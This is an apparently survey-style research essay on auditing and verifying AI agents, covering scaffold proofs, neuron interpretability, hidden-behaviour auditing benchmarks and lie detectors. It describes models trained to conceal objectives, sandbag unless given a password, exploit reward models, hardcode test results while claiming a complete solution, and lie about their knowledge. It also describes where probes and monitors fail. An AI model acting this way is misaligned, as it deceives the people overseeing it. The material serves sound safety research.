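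Even these proofs depend on how the network runs. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round. The organisers ran each proposed counterexample in one fixed version of the software and accepted it as refuting a rival's proof only if the rounded outputs violated the property exactly. Ladner and colleagues concede that whether a borderline case counts as a violation can depend on the details of execution. The correct answer is also generally not known beforehand, so an invalid proof can earn full points if no other tool finds a counterexample.

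### Do single neurons have one job?

If researchers could say what each part of a network does, a verifier might read a model somewhat like a Gwendolen program. Neurons are the obvious parts to start with, but Anthropic (2023) gave the standard view that many of them respond to mixtures of unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model reacts to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Much of the field therefore trained additional networks to separate the mixtures.

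*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) disputes this. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, treats the positive and negative activations of each neuron as separate units. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these units had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. Neurons that seem to detect a mixture of ideas often started with one and spread to related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still be included, and on what counts as a single thing.

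Work at Anthropic supports part of this. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel, and adds the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because one neuron could still do different things on different occasions. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, though generally ones that represent related concepts.

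Even if each neuron is readable, there may be too many to read. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the most active neurons for each token (a word or part of a word). In one model, keeping 7.8% of the neurons in the parts of the model selected for each token raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same error limit to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold.

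A convincing explanation can also be meaningless, since several common methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025). Their paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, calls for researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and state its uncertainty. A neuron's label is therefore a hypothesis supported by samples, and even a correct label does not show what the model believes or will do. Labels can still help auditors look for hidden behaviour, but some hidden behaviours are provably hard to find even with all the weights, assuming certain cryptographic problems are hard.

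### Proofs about the scaffold

A verifier can prove things about the scaffold without understanding the model. The trick is the one that Dennis and colleagues used for sensors, which is to assume that the model may return anything at all. Suppose that a purchasing agent's scaffold handles payments like this:

```
spent := 0
repeat:
  request := whatever the model returns
  if request is "pay amount" and amount > 0 and spent + amount ≤ 500:
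    spent := spent + amount
    send the payment to the bank
```

The agent never pays more than 500 euros in total. At the start it has paid nothing. If the total is within the limit before a request, it is also within the limit afterwards, because the scaffold either refuses the payment or has checked the new total. By induction, the total is within the limit after any number of requests. The proof needs the condition that the amount is positive. Without this condition, the model could request a payment of −400 euros, and if the bank ignored the request, the scaffold would then let the agent exceed the limit by 400 euros. The proof also assumes that the agent can reach the bank only through the scaffold.

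Several projects extend this approach to realistic agents. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes model checkers that record the task, the memory and the tool calls so far in each state, and treat the language model as an oracle that may give any answer. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small language for writing agents, and the language tracks where data came from. The proof assistant Lean has checked theorems about the interpreter that calls the model, and the guarantee applies to every agent written in the language. *AgentSPEX* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing workflows with explicit steps and branches so that a verifier could attach conditions to each step, but so far it mostly discusses proving those conditions as a possibility.

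*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) treats the model as an adversary and proves that a skill (a packaged ability that an agent can load) uses only the capabilities it declares. The proof covers the skill's script and the code that passes on its requests. Such proofs take a lot of work, so the paper proposes them only for skills that can do serious damage, such as those that make payments, and proposes testing for the rest.

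The weak point is usually the translation from language into formal terms. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) proves by induction, much as above, that no sequence of requests from a hostile model leads to an unsafe state. It assumes that the system faithfully translates the agent's intentions into formal terms, and acknowledges that doing so for open-ended language is still a research problem. A rule such as "pay only for goods we actually need" is harder to translate than an amount in euros.

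Treating the model as arbitrary also restricts which properties a verifier can prove. It works well for safety properties, but the verifier can't prove a liveness property such as "a bidder who wins pays" if the model has to request the payment, since an arbitrary model may never do so. The model also still chooses what to do within the limits that the scaffold enforces, so the purchasing agent, which can never spend more than 500 euros, may still spend all of it on the wrong thing.

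## Experiments that gave auditors different access to the same models

Nobody can yet prove what a language model will choose to do within the limits of its scaffold, so auditors look for evidence. To measure how much each kind of access helps auditors, researchers usually train a known behaviour into an ordinary model and train it not to disclose that behaviour. Auditors who do not know the behaviour then try to find it with different tools, and the researchers score each attempt against the known answer. Researchers call the altered model a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

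### A game with four teams

In 2025, Samuel Marks and co-authors at Anthropic ran a blind auditing game of this kind, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that one route was to inspect the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, which splits them into features that people can label. An auditor allowed to read the training data would have a more direct route, because the data included documents about the behaviour.

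A team can play an auditing game only once, since afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic therefore built an automated investigator with tools for chat and data analysis, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that its agents uncovered hidden goals in tests. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) later gave such agents a tool for reading activations. The agents could then successfully audit an intentionally misaligned model even without its training data.

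### How the tools work

Black-box tools change how an auditor questions the model. With prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues. With user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message, on the theory that its training against disclosure covers only the assistant's side. With text completion, the model continues plain text with no conversation. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, class these methods as black-box but note that some go beyond standard access, so a customer of a closed vendor agent may not be able to use those.

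A language model processes text in a series of layers. White-box tools work on activations, the vectors (lists of numbers) that each layer produces for every token.

- **The logit lens** applies the model's last step, which turns a vector into probabilities for the next word, to a vector from an earlier layer. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), one model gives hints about the word "smile" without ever writing it. The lens assigns "smile" a high probability at around layers 30 to 37.
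- **A sparse autoencoder** approximates each vector v as a sum f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where the d's are fixed directions from a large dictionary and almost all of the f's are zero. Another language model usually labels each direction by looking at texts in which its f is high. Cywiński and colleagues rank features by average strength times log(1/share of tokens on which the feature is active). A feature active on one token in a thousand therefore scores ten times as high as an equally strong one active on every second token.
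- **Steering** changes the activations. The auditor runs the model on pairs of texts, such as honest and dishonest answers, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and adds the difference while the model answers new questions.
- **An activation oracle** is a copy of the model that researchers have trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert a vector v into the oracle's input at a placeholder, whose own vector h becomes h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖. This scales v to the length of h. They trained their oracles on about a million examples, none of which came from a model with an implanted behaviour.
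- **A natural-language autoencoder** consists of two models. One describes a vector in words, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two together to make the rebuilt vector as accurate as possible.

An accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a true description. Training begins with Claude's guesses about what the model might be thinking. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that an autoencoder whose training started from entirely implausible guesses rebuilt activations nearly as well as usual, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

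### Models with a secret

Cywiński and colleagues compared black-box and white-box tools on models with three kinds of secret. The first kind of model gives hints about a secret word, the second follows a coded instruction in its prompt without revealing it, and the third adapts its advice to the user's gender but denies knowing it. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret from a single exchange, with or without the output of a tool.

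When the prompts asked for the secret directly, methods based on prefilling led the auditor to the coded instruction or the gender more than 90% of the time. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also worked better than the transcript alone on these two secrets, but by a smaller margin. A model can refuse to answer without using its secret, so in many runs the activations contained no trace of it. No method worked well on the secret word.

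Karvonen, Chua and colleagues tested activation oracles on the same kinds of model and got somewhat better results. The oracles found the secret word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool, and the coded instruction in 59%, compared with 52%. They matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three secrets.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular contexts. One version gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

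They implanted each behaviour in two ways. One version learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other learned from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown it. They then trained separate copies of each version against disclosure, using two methods. For both, they collected prompts that made the model disclose its behaviour and had another model rewrite the answers to remove the disclosure. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the rewritten answers. In KTO, a method that learns from good and bad examples, it also learned to avoid the original ones, which made the behaviour harder to uncover by questioning. With 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two kinds of training against disclosure, there were 56 models.

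The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in most settings it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible hidden behaviours, and the run succeeded if at least one was right. Each setting had 896 runs, with 16 on each model.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Successful runs |
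|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user persona sampling or text completion, with prompts it wrote itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Text completion, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with many prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with many prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
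| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The 58.0% success rate for text completion with a helper averages very different results. The tool succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models that had learned from documents. Since all four groups are the same size, its average on the models that had learned from conversations must have been about 31%. The tool elicits plain text, which is also what the first two groups had learned from, so much of its success may come from this match.

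White-box results also depended on the target. On document-trained models with supervised fine-tuning against disclosure, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the matching conversation-trained models, the rate stayed at about 34%. With KTO instead, the white-box tools did worse than chat alone, by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 on conversation-trained ones. The conversation-trained KTO models were the hardest to audit, where nine of the twelve tools lowered the success rate and none raised it by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group a real model with a hidden behaviour would resemble.

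The benchmark does not measure false alarms, because all 56 models have a hidden behaviour and the investigator always names ten candidates. In a real audit, the investigator would have to decide whether the model has any hidden behaviour and which of the ten candidates to believe.

### Evidence that the investigator does not use

Some tools produced good evidence that did not lead the investigator to the answer, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Often the investigator did not use the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper model, the investigator never called it. When it had prefilling, it often supplied opening words that the audited model would probably have chosen anyway. The helper model closes much of this gap by writing varied prompts and running them all automatically.

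A tool can also distract the investigating agent. Petri's default scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. Agents that read its summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them spent those questions on ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. In 41 of 64 runs, they identified the model that defers to users even when the users are wrong, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone. But they identified the model that withholds information to protect animals in only 37 runs, compared with 60. Steering the target towards honesty was worse, because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

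An agent may fail to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model hardcodes the expected test results when a programming problem is impossible, then presents this as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder returned features about input and output formats in programming contests. The agents responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour.

When the investigator did follow up, the same kind of tool could help a lot. One document-trained model is sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific legislation comes up. With chat alone, the agent identified this in 1 run out of 16. A sparse autoencoder raised that to 8, an activation oracle to 14, and prefilling with a helper to 15. No white-box tool helped with the model that favours Anthropic researchers. User persona sampling with a helper worked because the model wrote messages from users who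 said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test.

### Harmless models that look suspicious

The UK AI Security Institute led a game that did include harmless models, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team prepared five models. Three were harmless, and two were sandbaggers, which concealed their abilities by underperforming on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The red team could also add distractions, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives. A blue team then had to identify the sandbaggers.

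The blue team spent 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and probes (simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in activations) and classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly labelled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. The sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their transcripts looked like ordinary incompetence. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but they also reacted to the distractions.

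The blue team then had another 80 person-hours, during which it could train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on one correct worked example was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance without the password. But training sometimes improved harmless models too, so improvement alone did not identify a sandbagger. The trial game and the final game used ten models in total and only one blue team, so the results do not give a reliable detection rate.

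Concealment probably explains much of the difficulty. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human working with an automated agent audited two harmless models and three that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it. They identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models.

### Newer tools, and what the model will explain

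Another approach is to train the model to describe itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of variants of one model, each with a known behaviour, then trained a single add-on to the weights (an adapter) that makes any variant describe its behaviour when asked. On AuditBench, an investigator with this adapter succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool they compared. The advantage over black-box methods may be smaller than these figures suggest, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for text completion.

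The adapter also raises false alarms. It reported sandbagging in 33.0% of its answers about the two UK sandbaggers and in 15.8% of its answers about similar models that do not sandbag. On an open copy of the model from the four-team game, it revealed 16 of 52 implanted behaviours, compared with two for the model without the adapter. It never stated the objective behind these behaviours, which was to score well with reward models.

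In all these comparisons, a tool might succeed only because it gets the model to say something that better questions would also have revealed. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 720 small models that make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. For example, a rule for buying a car might depend on the car's price and colour. Some models had learned to explain their rule correctly, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and had to predict other decisions by the same model. Guessing would be right about half the time.

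| What the auditor had besides ten decisions | No explanation trained | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation, obtained by prefilling | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients, in their best variant | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| The logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |

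Gradients, which measure how much a small change in each part of the input would change the decision, were the only white-box method that reliably helped. Asking the model worked even better if it explained itself truthfully. Zhong and colleagues suggest that gradients show which parts of the input affect the decision, while the other methods mostly show which parts are present. A simple program that knew only the general form of the rules, and could not look inside the model, scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5%, so knowing what kind of behaviour to look for gave much of the same benefit.

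They also prove a bound on what a white-box tool can add:

0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(I/2)

A is the best possible accuracy given the information in brackets, where D is the observed decisions, V is the model's explanation and W is the tool's output. I is the information, in nats, that W adds about the model's next decision beyond what D, V and the new input provide. Adding W cannot lower A, because an ideal auditor can ignore a useless tool. When white-box tools lowered the success rate on AuditBench, the loss therefore came from how the investigator used its tools and from its limited budget.

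### Implanted and natural behaviours

An implanted behaviour can be unrealistically easy to find, because training on a narrow subject may leave traces of that subject in the activations even when the model reads unrelated text. In an early draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues did not mix ordinary conversations into the training for two kinds of secret, and white-box tools were unrealistically good at finding the secret word. They later used ten times as many unrelated examples as relevant ones.

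Szablewski and colleagues measured how much the training method affects auditing results. They trained 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in military conversations, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases on average in the first set of models, and in 16.3% in a second set that had learned the quirks by imitating the first set's outputs. They identified it in 10.8% of cases in models that had acquired the quirk within an ordinary stage of their training, which is probably closer to how a natural behaviour arises. The best results generally required comparing the model with a version that lacks the quirk, and many frontier models have no obvious counterpart of this kind.

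Implanting a behaviour can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the training had damaged some of the *Pando* models, whose conversation scores were 85.7% of the original model's. They retrained 80 of the models by a gentler method. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Some of the poor results for white-box tools may therefore reflect damage to the models.

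Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied natural behaviours in *Would this change your answer?* They looked for odd answers to real users' prompts and tested what caused them. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then gave an auditor the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour.

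Activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders did not improve the auditor's predictions. The auditor was Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than the AuditBench investigator, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with the tools. Claude Fable 5 also spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings, without success. The tools usually showed both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a causal connection between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included a causal connection in only 0.6% of cases.

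In AuditBench the auditor has to discover the behaviour, whereas here the auditor knows the behaviour and has to judge its cause. An implanted behaviour often shows up in the activations as a subject that isn't in the prompt, which an auditor can notice, but the cause of a natural behaviour may be an ordinary phrase in the prompt.

Despite the negative result, the information may still be in the model. The activations may hold it in a form that current tools cannot put into words, or an auditor may need to trace the computation through the weights. The tools are also changing quickly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, improved the autoencoders' results on auditing tasks by using activations from several layers and positions, and reduced false claims. They also found that training an autoencoder for longer could make it worse at some of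 these tasks.

Anyone with black-box access could have settled the question about the random-number function by renaming the inputs and running the model again. Auditors most need white-box tools for questions that no such experiment can answer, such as whether a model changed its behaviour because it recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. Nobody knows the correct answers to those questions, so researchers have to estimate a tool's reliability from cases where the answer is known.

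## Experiments on whether a model believes what it says

Unlike a Gwendolen agent, a language model has no list of beliefs to check, so researchers have built lie detectors. These use the model's activations, written reasoning or answers to estimate whether it believes what it has just written.

Most of this work defines a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it is trying to mislead anyone. This can differ greatly from ordinary usage. In an example from EleutherAI, a research group that entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026, a model announces that it will give a deceptive answer, then writes that Ankara is a city in Luxembourg. The statement counts as a lie even though it misleads nobody. The definition also excludes true statements chosen to mislead, so the detectors test something close to FIPA's sincerity condition rather than honesty in general.

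### How a linear probe works

The simplest detector that reads activations is a linear probe. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a well-known set of them in 2025. Building one takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the same statements of fact twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. At one layer, record the activation vector v for each token.
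2. Find a direction w that separates the two groups. The simplest choice is the average dishonest vector minus the average honest one. Apollo used logistic regression, which chooses w and a constant b so that 1/(1 + e^(−(w·v + b))) is as close as possible to 1 for dishonest examples and 0 for honest ones.
3. Score a new answer by calculating w·v for each of its tokens and taking the average.
4. Score a set of ordinary, harmless answers and choose a threshold that only 1% of them exceed. Flag any new answer above it.

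Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, with an honest average of (1, 3) and a dishonest average of (4, 2). Then w is (3, −1), and the two averages score 0 and 10. A new answer at (3, 2) scores 7, which is closer to the dishonest average.

Apollo reported that a probe of this kind detected at least 96% of lies with a 1% false alarm rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the released code. The code set the threshold using individual tokens pooled from all the harmless answers, rather than whole answers. With the threshold corrected, the probe detected 73.2% of the lies in a role-playing dataset.

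### Results on other kinds of lie

Researchers often compare detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random lie gets a higher score than a random honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98 for a detector on Llama 3.3 70B, but this figure pools lies the model was instructed to tell with lies it told without instruction. The detector separated the instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly but barely separated the uninstructed ones.

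*Liars' Bench*, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published in November 2025, tests detectors on a wider range. It contains lies and honest answers from open models, sorted by the model's reason for lying and by what the belief is about. In many of its settings, a linear probe and a detector based on word probabilities did little better than guessing. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested more types of probe on four of its datasets. These are their AUROC results for one model, Mistral Small 3.1, at a layer about two thirds of the way through:

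| The lie | Linear probe trained on other lies | Probe trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| The model misdescribes itself, for example by claiming to be human, because its instructions ask it to | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| It denies knowing the user's gender, which it learned in training | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| It picks a wrong answer to a question asked for a harmful purpose | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| It denies knowing how to do something dangerous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

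A score of 0.13 is much worse than guessing, because the probe gave the honest answer the higher score 87% of the time. The last column suggests that the activations contain the information, but finding it took labelled examples of the same kind of lie, which an auditor looking for an unknown lie does not have.

Training the whole model as a detector, instead of a small probe, does not solve this. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. Adding more varied lies to the training data did not help.

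### What the probes had learned

A probe trained on a model that was told to be honest or dishonest may learn to detect the instruction, or obedience to it, rather than lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions such as "What is 7 + 6?" and a request to put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", ignored the requested format, while the false answer, "[11]", followed it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5, including Apollo's instruction-based probe, which scored 0.17. The exception was a probe whose direction was reversed, and it failed on other tests. The probes had apparently learned to treat disobedience as a sign of lying. This may also explain the 0.13 in the table, because a model that denies having dangerous knowledge is lying in a way its safety training encourages.

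Von Klinski and colleagues also had models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Apollo's probe scored 0.862 when the true answers came from a normal assistant and the false ones from the character. It scored 0.438 when both answers followed the same character prompt, so it had probably relied on the prompt. A new probe, trained partly on questions where the instructions required the false answer, scored 0.976 on that second test. They expect that other confounders remain.

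Detectors that read only text can make similar mistakes. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested one on models that deliberately underperform (*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*). The detector had learned to recognise the models, so it caught 89% of cases when the honest and deceptive answers came from different models, but 2% when they came from the same model.

### What white-box access adds

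In 2025 Avi Parrack and colleagues proposed judging probes by their black-to-white performance boost, which is how much better a detector does with white-box access than with black-box access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe the advantage they found as weak in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, where they measure the same gain in more detail. Goyal, Cen and Ho trained detectors on instructed lies from four models, giving the detectors the text, then a summary of the word probabilities, then hidden layers one at a time. The layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer raised it by 0.01 or less.

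More data partly made up for the lack of access to hidden layers. The AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 labelled transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. The gain also depended on the model, since the text alone gave 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. On new kinds of lie, the average was only 0.67 even with full access.

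In the July contest, white-box access added even less. EleutherAI's black-box entry scored 0.926 and its white-box entry 0.945, while the leading team scored about 0.95 and 0.97. EleutherAI's black-box entry used a small language model as a judge, which answered each question itself and then checked the suspect's claims. This works well on false statements about public facts, which made up much of the contest.

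A judge can sometimes detect a lie even when the answer contains no information. EleutherAI chose 60 trivia questions that the model Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then attached the same reply to all of them: "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." Three judges could partly tell which denials were false, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Whether a judge could answer the question itself was a better predictor, at about 0.82. Models learn from much the same text, so what one knows is a fair guide to what another knows. This doesn't help with a bidder's secret price limit, because no other model has read about it.

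*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for probes so far. The researchers trained larger probes, which read several layers and many tokens, on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. They then tested the probes on agents secretly instructed to carry out a second task. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The difference is small, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the largest Qwen model's covert steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3 did. The strongest closed models could not be tested fairly as monitors because their vendors blocked many of the requests.

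A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many cases when false alarms are kept low. *AgentDecept* (2026) ran the records of Gemini agents through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations for signs that the agent had falsified something. The AUROC was 0.979, but the probe detected only 56.8% of the cases at a 2% false-alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%. Anyone with the records could use this method on a closed agent, but it shows how another model represents the records, not what Gemini believed.

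### Written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is also an output, but it is not addressed to the user, and vendors often hide or summarise it. It can reveal a belief directly. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to believe that its user is a woman and to deny knowing this. When asked for a French translation, the model reasoned that it should use feminine forms and wrote "je suis allée". When asked about the user's gender, it reasoned that it knew the user was female and should deny knowing this, then did so.

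The researchers trained 13 such models and compared four detectors by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly. A judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82. A probe applied after the question "did you lie?" scored 0.65, Apollo's probe 0.52 and a detector based on word probabilities 0.50. The comparison favours the judge because the researchers had kept only the runs in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief.

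When models were instructed to lie about trivia, the judge scored 0.95 or more on most of the stronger reasoning models but only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which does not write out its reasoning first. The judge therefore seems to have relied on the written reasoning rather than checking the facts.

Reasoning can also leave out what drove the answer. Hopkins and colleagues showed models example questions in which a star marked the correct option, then starred a wrong option in a new question. The models often chose the starred option and justified it by the question's content, without mentioning the star. The share of responses the researchers labelled as lies in this setting rose from 51% to 78% as model size increased from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters. They acknowledge that "lie" may be the wrong word. The part of the computation that produces the explanation may have no information about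 the star's influence, in which case the explanation is false but sincere.

Studies disagree about how long written reasoning will remain useful as evidence. Tomek Korbak and colleagues described this evidence as fragile in 2025. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have both since reported training that accidentally put pressure on written reasoning. A model under such pressure might learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. Models can also do more and more without writing anything down. However, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues found in 2026 that reasoning models struggle to control what they write in their reasoning, which makes deliberate concealment harder for now.

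### The problem of ground truth

To test a lie detector, researchers need answers that they know the model believed to be false. They cannot observe the belief directly, so they usually label answers by inferring it from what the model says under other conditions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that this undermines existing tests. If a probe agrees with the labels, it has only reproduced a judgement based on behaviour, and if it disagrees, researchers cannot tell whether the probe or the label is wrong.

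Their examples show how easily an answer can be mislabelled as deceptive. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be acting on reflex, like an opossum playing dead. A model told to play a deceptive character may be acting a part. A prompt may also change what the model believes, so an answer that contradicts its earlier one may be sincere.

Labels are unreliable in practice too. When Hopkins and colleagues had a judge model with full information review their labels, about 25% changed. Cooney and colleagues ran an automated checker on the *Liars' Bench* set in which models pick wrong answers to harmful questions. The checker disagreed with the answer marked as correct in 34% of the samples labelled as lies. Some of the probes' poor results on that set may therefore be due to wrong labels.

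Cooney and colleagues also point out that the tests are circular, because researchers must first detect a lie by some method to prove that a test model is lying. The tests therefore contain only lies that at least one method can already detect, and these may be easier to detect than others.

When researchers train a belief into a model, the training data gives them some evidence of what the model believes that doesn't come from its answers. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) trained models on 40,000 invented documents that treated a false claim as true, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F. The models used the false temperature when writing software for an oven, and mostly kept their implanted beliefs when another model argued against them. In tests with linear probes, the models' internal representations of plausible implanted claims resembled those of genuine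 knowledge.

Prompts worked less well. Models given a false claim in a prompt used it in their tasks but often abandoned it when challenged, and their activations for the claim still differed from those for genuine knowledge. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), models trained to adopt the facts listed in their prompts did better than models given only a prompt, but still abandoned those facts when challenged repeatedly.

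A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. There may be no single answer to whether such a model believes the law.

Hollinsworth and colleagues used models with implanted goals to test whether a probe can detect more than the transcript shows. Two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal that only one of them had. The probe separated the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.995. On its own, this result could mean that the probe was telling the two models apart, as Lin's text detector did. But Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared denials within each of eight models, testing whether the probe could separate denials of the model's own goal from denials of goals it did not have. The AUROC was at least 0.90 for five models, 0.81 and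 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last. In this comparison, the probe could have been detecting the subject of the question rather than whether the denial was true, but neither alternative explains both results.

The eighth model had learned to do badly on mathematics questions in English. The researchers argue that it may not have believed it had this goal when they asked, and cite evidence from activation oracles. Once the conversation included an example of the behaviour, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93. They may well be right, but researchers can always explain a probe's failure by saying that the model lacked the belief, so someone has to establish independently whether the model held it.

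Another reply is to steer the model. If a direction represents what the model takes to be true, steering along it should change the answers. Moustafa and colleagues describe earlier work in which this made a model substantially more truthful on a standard benchmark. This shows that the direction affects what the model says, but not that it represents belief. In AuditBench, steering towards honesty often produced false confessions. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found cases where success at detecting deception did not go with success at controlling it, so a direction that detects a lie well need not be a cause of it.

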